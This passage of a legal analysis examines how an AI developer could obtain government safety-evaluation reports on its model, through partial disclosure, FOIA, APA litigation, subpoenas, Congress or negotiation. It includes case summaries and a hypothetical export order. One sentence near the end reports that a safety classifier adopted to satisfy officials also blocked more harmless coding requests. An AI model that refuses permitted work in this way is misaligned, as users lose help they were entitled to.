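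Finally, the government can argue that releasing a report it did not use would confuse people about why it acted. This concern is reasonable if Report B makes newspaper headlines, but it is a weak reason to withhold the report from a developer whose engineers understand the tests. Omitting a report can also mislead readers.

### Ways to disclose part of an evaluation

An agency rarely has to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. The methods differ in how well they meet each concern about secrecy.

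| Method | Keeps test questions useful? | Keeps findings from attackers? | Protects frankness? | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Yes | Yes, if it omits methods of attack | Mostly | It can't check the result |
| Redacted report | Yes, if the tasks are removed | Mostly | Yes, if advice and names are removed | It may lose the detail it needs |
| Protective order | Partly | Mostly | No | Its own engineers may not be allowed to read the report |
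| Security-cleared lawyers and experts | Yes | Yes | Partly | They can't discuss the secrets with the company |
| Independent reviewer | Yes | Yes | Partly | It doesn't see the report |
| Delayed release | Until the release date | Yes, if the flaws are fixed first | No | The report may arrive too late |

A summary is the easiest option, but it depends on the writer's honesty and skill. A developer cannot respond to a claim as vague as "the model showed concerning capabilities," so a useful summary should include the number of attempts, the token limit, whether the safeguards were on, and any known faults in the test.

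Redaction keeps the original wording, but readers often can't tell whether the missing parts matter. The evaluation group METR, for example, removed some context from its published *Frontier Risk Report* without marking each omission. For reports by outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies be able to redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and that evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. An agency could likewise ask the contractor who wrote Report B to confirm that the redacted version still gives a fair account of the results.

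A protective order is a judge's order that limits who may read a document and what they may do with it. American courts use these orders routinely in disputes between competitors, often with an "attorneys' eyes only" category for the most sensitive material. For an AI evaluation, the judge should usually let a technical expert read it too. If the main worry is that the developer will train on the questions, the judge could let one or two of the developer's engineers read the evaluation on condition that they not work on training for a set period.

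Lawyers with security clearances have read classified material in the Guantánamo Bay cases, although the government decides who gets a clearance. In Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury (2012), the government had frozen a charity's assets partly on the basis of classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer read the evidence, but the charity lost on this point because the judges thought the failure had made no difference. The decision could still help a developer, particularly one that already employs people with clearances because it sells to the military.

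An independent reviewer suits Report C best. A federal judge can appoint a technical expert or a "special master", who handles complex tasks for the court. The reviewer could read all three reports and tell the judge whether Report C contradicts Report A on any important point. This would protect the secrets almost completely and give the developer some benefit from a report it can't read. The reviewer would need a security clearance and no financial ties to either side, and few people with the right skills meet both requirements.

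These methods also don't settle who decides what to withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for researchers that a testing office could adapt. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to determine who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether redaction or another milder measure would be enough. It would choose a level of disclosure and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. A public log would record the categories of withheld material and the names of those who approved the restriction. Anyone who objected could get a second review by a committee with at least half its members new to the case.

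Navaie wrote the procedure for published research, not government secrets. Officials could not always put a classified test in a public log, and they could refuse to confirm that it took place. For Report B and the unclassified part of Report C, however, the developer would learn from even a short log entry that the report exists, which it does not learn under Oceana.

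## Ways a developer can try to obtain a report in the United States

A developer that wants a US government evaluation of its model can ask the testers for it, request it under FOIA, seek it in a lawsuit against the agency, subpoena it in a lawsuit against another party, or persuade Congress to ask for it. The quick routes depend on officials' goodwill, and those a court can enforce usually take months or years. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a developer in the same position would probably have to decide how to respond before any court made the government hand over a report.

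| Route | What it can reach | Likely time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking under the testing agreement | Whatever the testing office will share, possibly including Report C | Days or weeks | Almost none |
| FOIA request and suit | Any report the agency holds, subject to exemptions | A month on paper, often years in practice | Low until the developer sues |
| Motion to complete the record | Reports the official considered, such as Report B | Months | A full lawsuit |
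| Discovery | Any relevant report, including Report C | Many months | A full lawsuit, with extra work |
| Subpoena in another case | A contractor's copy of Report B and its logs | Months | Depends on a suitable case |
| Congress | Any report, including classified parts, but for Congress to read | Weeks, or never | Political goodwill |

### Asking the testers

A developer can start by requesting the report under its testing agreement with CAISI. The request takes only a letter, and CAISI can share results in confidence without giving them to competitors. But CAISI has promised only feedback in its announcements, so a developer's claim to a full report depends on the agreement's wording, which isn't public.

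A developer renewing its agreement could ask for the transcripts, a copy of each report within a fixed number of days, and notice whenever the office passes results to another agency. Even a clear promise would be hard to enforce, because a company that sues the government for breach of contract can generally win only money.

Because participation is voluntary, a developer's main leverage is that it can withhold its next model from testing. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can impose an export licence requirement by letter. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary review framework.

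The agreement won't help the developer get Report B if a different agency hired the contractor. The developer may not know Report B exists. But agencies publish most of their unclassified contracts online, so searching them for testing work might turn up the contractor's name.

### How a FOIA request works

Under FOIA, a requester doesn't have to show that an official read the report or relied on it. The agency only has to hold the report, so a request can cover Report C as well as Reports A and B. FOIA also applies to export controls, which Congress exempted from most of the APA.

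The agency has 20 working days to respond, with an extension in unusual circumstances. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency, which has another 20 working days to decide. If the agency misses a deadline, the requester can sue. A court may rule against a requester who sues too early. In October 2026, a judge in Washington did so at an early stage of a case brought by the nonprofit Public Citizen, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

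FOIA covers only documents that the agency created or obtained. In Forsham v. Harris (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, because the researchers had kept them and the government had never asked for them. If the contractor in the hypothetical case delivered a report but kept the transcripts, a FOIA request would probably reach only the report.

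The developer also has to consider who else will read the report, because an agency that releases a document to one requester generally can't refuse it to the next. Others can also request it first. The Washington Post, for example, sued for federal data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's. In March 2026 a judge let the government withhold some of Tesla's information as confidential but did not allow this for other manufacturers, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). If a journalist requests Report A, the developer could end up arguing against its release.

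Filing a suit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia costs $405, according to the docket in *Husch Blackwell LLP v. Department of Commerce* (2024), but lawyers cost far more. A successful requester can ask the government to pay its legal fees. Judges consider the requester's motives, and in a March 2026 award the judge counted the plaintiff's non-commercial, journalistic purpose in his favour. A developer trying to get its product back on sale would have a weaker case on that point because its motive is commercial.

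### Husch Blackwell v. Department of Commerce

The closest FOIA case to a developer's situation concerns Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of memory chips. In December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the company and its Japanese subsidiary on the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert goods to Huawei and Hikvision, which were already listed.

A committee of five departments makes these decisions. The companies' law firm, Husch Blackwell, believed that the committee had received a written proposal setting out the facts against each company. On 27 September 2023, the firm asked BIS for the two proposals and their attachments. It also sent ten requests to the committee's member departments, most of which forwarded them to BIS.

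According to Husch Blackwell's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), BIS replied after four months that it had found 553 pages and would release none of them. It cited national security, the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act, internal deliberations and personal privacy. The firm appealed in February 2024, asked about the appeal nine times, and sued on 25 September 2024, having received no decision.

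BIS later released ten pages in full, parts of 124 others and seven more pages, but withheld about 410 pages in full. In October 2025, nearly 25 months after the request, Judge John Bates ruled that BIS had not justified withholding the rest. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) reports that BIS had said the release would cause "grave damage" to national security without explaining how. Bates also thought BIS had read the confidentiality section too broadly. That section protects information that the government receives through export control work, such as licence applications, and he couldn't tell whether the withheld memoranda contained any such information.

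Bates pointed out that Congress wanted the export control system to be transparent. Under an earlier law, Congress had refused Commerce's request to exempt from disclosure all the information that companies submitted. But Bates did not order BIS to release anything. He denied both sides' motions and declined to read the documents himself at that stage, giving BIS a chance to explain itself better.

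BIS renewed its motion, and Bates granted it on 7 April 2026, according to FOIA Advisor. This time BIS had explained that the documents could reveal the targets of US intelligence gathering and the methods and priorities of export enforcement. Bates also accepted its argument under the confidentiality section, and held that BIS did not have to release the harmless parts of documents that the section protects. The case had taken about two and a half years from the first request, roughly 50 times as long as the June 2026 order lasted.

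An AI developer would have a better argument on national security, because a test of its own model is unlikely to reveal whom the United States is spying on. The confidentiality section is the bigger obstacle. If BIS asked CAISI to test a model because it was considering an export control, BIS could say it obtained the report through export control work. If CAISI had already tested the model under a voluntary agreement, the developer could argue that the section doesn't apply. Even if the section applies, the Commerce Secretary can release the report when doing so is in the national interest.

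### Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director

A second case moved much faster, but the requester still got almost nothing. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the government's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release and about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which agencies and AI companies find and fix software flaws. It sent the requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury.

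According to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and Protect Democracy appealed the next day. The nonprofit sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues.

The science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the text of the framework and its legal basis. The Information reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September.

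The government refused anyway on 30 October, in a letter from ONCD on behalf of all four defendants, with an index of what they were withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and were withholding every page:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | Classified information, a cybersecurity statute, internal advice |
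| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | Classified information, the same statute, confidential business information |

The government offered the draft executive order as the record of the framework's legal basis and listed no document setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

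Some of these grounds look open to challenge. The framework is finished, and a finished policy is hard to treat as advice. The nonprofit Protect Democracy argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the June executive order called for secrecy only about the method for deciding which models the framework covers. But a judge may defer to the government on classification, as Bates eventually did, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by early November.

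The lawsuit led to an index 12 weeks after the request. For a developer, an index might be nearly as useful as a document, because it could show that Report C exists, when the testers wrote it and how long it is. By contrast, an agency defending an order under the APA may not have to list the documents it leaves out of the administrative record. Even under FOIA, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists in the most sensitive cases.

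AI companies had already received the 28 messages. A developer on good terms with the government can know much more about the framework than a member of the public who sues.

### Expedited processing and injunctions

If Anthropic had sent BIS a FOIA request on the evening of 12 June, the agency's usual deadline of 20 working days would have fallen in mid-July, two weeks after Commerce withdrew the order. A requester can ask an agency to handle a FOIA request ahead of others, and the agency must decide within 10 days whether to do so. If it refuses or misses that deadline, the requester can sue without waiting for the usual deadline, which is how Protect Democracy could sue after 25 days.

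The benefit depends on how many requests are already waiting. The Office of the National Cyber Director processed 110 requests between April and June and still had 144 overdue, according to its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026). At that pace, a new request at the back of the queue would wait about four months.

To have a Freedom of Information Act request expedited, a requester normally has to show either a threat to somebody's life or safety, or an urgent need to inform the public. The second ground is open only to people "primarily engaged in disseminating information", a test that an AI developer would almost certainly fail. According to FOIA Advisor, a judge decided in September 2026 that one publisher of information did not meet it, though the judge described the question as a close call.

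The Commerce Department's rules also allow faster treatment of a request to prevent the loss of "substantial due process rights". This ground fits a developer better, because the developer could argue that it needs the evaluation to answer an order already in force.

Expedited processing doesn't guarantee a quick answer, because the agency then only has to act "as soon as practicable". A preliminary injunction can add a deadline, but judges are reluctant to grant one. In April 2026 the group American Oversight sought one to get Justice Department training documents before former Attorney General Pam Bondi testified to Congress. The judge refused because the group had not shown that it was entitled to expedited processing, and added that the documents would still be useful after she testified. In another case, according to FOIA Advisor, the judge found that the request deserved expedited processing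 but did not order the Justice Department to produce documents as quickly as the requester wanted.

A developer could argue more convincingly that the information it seeks will go stale, because its model loses customers every week and a newer model will soon replace it. But even the timetable Protect Democracy proposed in its motion allowed 54 days from request to production, three times as long as the June order lasted.

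Courts also give agencies more time when their FOIA offices are overloaded. On 23 October 2026 a judge paused a 2024 suit against the FDA for another six months, the third such extension, according to FOIA Advisor.

### Suing over the order itself

A lawsuit against the order can reveal the government's reasons faster than a FOIA request. Anthropic sued over its supply-chain label on 9 March 2026 and immediately asked for a preliminary injunction. The government opposed the injunction with a sworn statement by Under Secretary Emil Michael dated 17 March. Anthropic won the injunction on 26 March, 17 days after suing, and had by then learned the factual basis for the label through the case.

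WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, also won an injunction in 2026, against its inclusion on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the listing to a "scarlet letter" in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he found factual flaws in all three of the department's reasons for the listing.

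At an early injunction hearing, the government mostly discloses the evidence it wants to use, such as Report A. To get Report B, the developer would normally wait for the agency to file its record and, if the report was missing, ask the judge to order the agency to add it.

Constitutional claims can give a developer access to more documents than APA claims. Judge Rita Lin, ruling for Anthropic in the Northern District of California, wrote that judges reviewing constitutional claims may look beyond the agency's record. She cited decisions allowing discovery where a constitutional claim differs meaningfully from the APA claims. This matters most for export controls, because a developer can't use the APA but can still claim that officials punished it for its speech or denied it due process. Discovery could also reach Report C, which was never in the official's file. But a developer would need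 facts to support the claim. Anthropic had public posts by the President and the Defense Secretary attacking the company, while most developers would have only a letter.

### Subpoenas and Congress

A developer can seek a report through another lawsuit it is already in. If a customer sued the developer over the lost model, claiming that poor safeguards caused the order, Report B would be relevant evidence and the developer could subpoena it.

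Federal officials can resist a subpoena. In United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen (1951), a prisoner subpoenaed FBI records for his case, and the Supreme Court held that a judge could not punish an agent for refusing to hand them over when the Attorney General's rules forbade it. Most departments now have such rules. Federal courts can review a refusal, though some defer to the agency more than others. State courts generally can't enforce a subpoena against a federal agency.

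The contractor is easier to subpoena than the government because it is a private company, and it may also hold the logs. A confidentiality clause in its contract would not normally defeat a subpoena, though the government could intervene to claim a privilege. The main limitation is that the developer needs a genuine lawsuit in which the report is relevant.

Congress can see material that the developer can't, including classified reports. In the June letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo, four House members asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the evaluations and offered to meet in a classified session. But they wrote as individual members, so they could not force him to answer.

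Under the Export Control Reform Act, the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can require the Commerce Department to hand over information it obtained under the Act. The committee can't publish what companies submitted in confidence unless it decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. Committees can also issue subpoenas, although enforcing one against the executive branch can take years.

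None of this gives the developer a right to the report, but a hearing may produce a useful clue, such as Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's remark in July about CAISI's role. However, a committee could become interested in Report A and publish that instead.

### What a developer gets if it wins

| Successful claim | What the developer receives | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| FOIA suit | All or part of a report | Nothing |
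| Motion to complete the record | Report B, in the court file | Nothing yet, but the judge reviews the order with Report B in view |
| Due process claim | The unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply | Often stays in force while the agency decides again |
| Claim that the order was arbitrary | Not necessarily any report | The judge sets it aside, or sends it back to the agency |

Under the APA, a developer that proves the agency made a mistake can still lose if the mistake did no harm. In Shinseki v. Sanders (2009), the Supreme Court held that the party challenging an agency normally has to show that the mistake caused harm. The Ninth Circuit is stricter with agencies and treats a mistake as harmless only if it clearly did not affect the procedure or the result.

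Judge Lin used the Ninth Circuit's test against the Defense Department, which had skipped steps that the supply-chain statute required. The department stressed Secretary Pete Hegseth's commitment to his decision, but she answered that fuller information might still have changed his mind.

A developer that wants to use Report B should therefore explain exactly what it would have told the official about the safeguards. If the official had already answered that argument in writing, the official would have a good argument that showing the developer the report would have changed nothing.

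If the order was unlawful, judges usually set it aside, which lawyers call vacatur. They can instead leave it in force while the agency reconsiders it. To decide, they weigh the seriousness of the mistake against the disruption of removing the order. The government asked Lin to leave the supply-chain label in place. She refused because the government's mistakes went beyond procedure and it had shown no harm from five months without the label.

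An agency that had restricted a dangerous model could make a stronger case for keeping its order in force. If a judge set the order aside, the model could be back on sale within hours, and attackers could use it before the agency could write a better explanation. A developer whose only complaint was that it never saw Report B might therefore get a new procedure but no immediate relief, as Hesai did. The agency could then read the developer's reply, explain why Report B had not changed its mind, and issue the same order again.

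### Why a developer may negotiate

Anthropic responded to the June order by talking to officials and changing its safeguards rather than suing, and it had both models back on sale within three weeks. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster and better results by cooperating than by going to court.

The evidence for that advice is mixed, because Anthropic's suit over the supply-chain label also brought relief within three weeks. But that suit relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act and on unusually hostile public statements. Against an export control, the company would have had a much weaker case and would have gone without sales while the case continued.

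In negotiation, a developer can also address an official's safety concerns by fixing the flaw and inviting the government to test again, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. In a lawsuit, a judge can only review the decision that officials made on the old evidence. The developer may also want to avoid a public fight over Report A just before the same testers evaluate its next model.

The drawbacks can be serious. The classifier that satisfied officials also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the next developer to receive such a letter can't rely on a precedent.

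A developer that negotiates could still make its changes conditional on receiving transcripts of the test that worried officials. Its engineers need those transcripts anyway to fix the flaw, and officials might well agree to this more readily than to a demand for every report they hold.

### The best routes to Reports B and C

For Report B, the best route is usually a lawsuit under the APA, because the official had the report and it belongs in the administrative record. Before suing, the developer should write to the agency to ask for every evaluation of its model and enclose its own safeguard tests. If the agency then leaves Report B out of the record, the letter will make it harder for the agency to claim the omission was an oversight. The developer would still need proof that the report reached the official.

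If the order is an export control, the developer can't count on getting a record. It should ask for Report B during negotiations and file a FOIA request at the same time, though the confidentiality section may defeat the FOIA request. If negotiations fail, it can bring a constitutional claim and ask for discovery. Subpoenaing the contractor is worth trying if the developer is already involved in a suitable case.

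For Report C, the developer should first ask the testing office. The office tested a model that the developer supplied and needs its cooperation for future tests, so it may be willing to share the unclassified results, or at least a summary. A FOIA request could add pressure and might produce an index confirming that the report exists. For the classified part, the most realistic hope is that a congressional committee or a judge reads it and asks the agency about any conflict with Report A.

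Neither route is likely to produce Report C within the first weeks of an order. A developer should therefore ask for the results and file the FOIA request as soon as each round of government testing ends.
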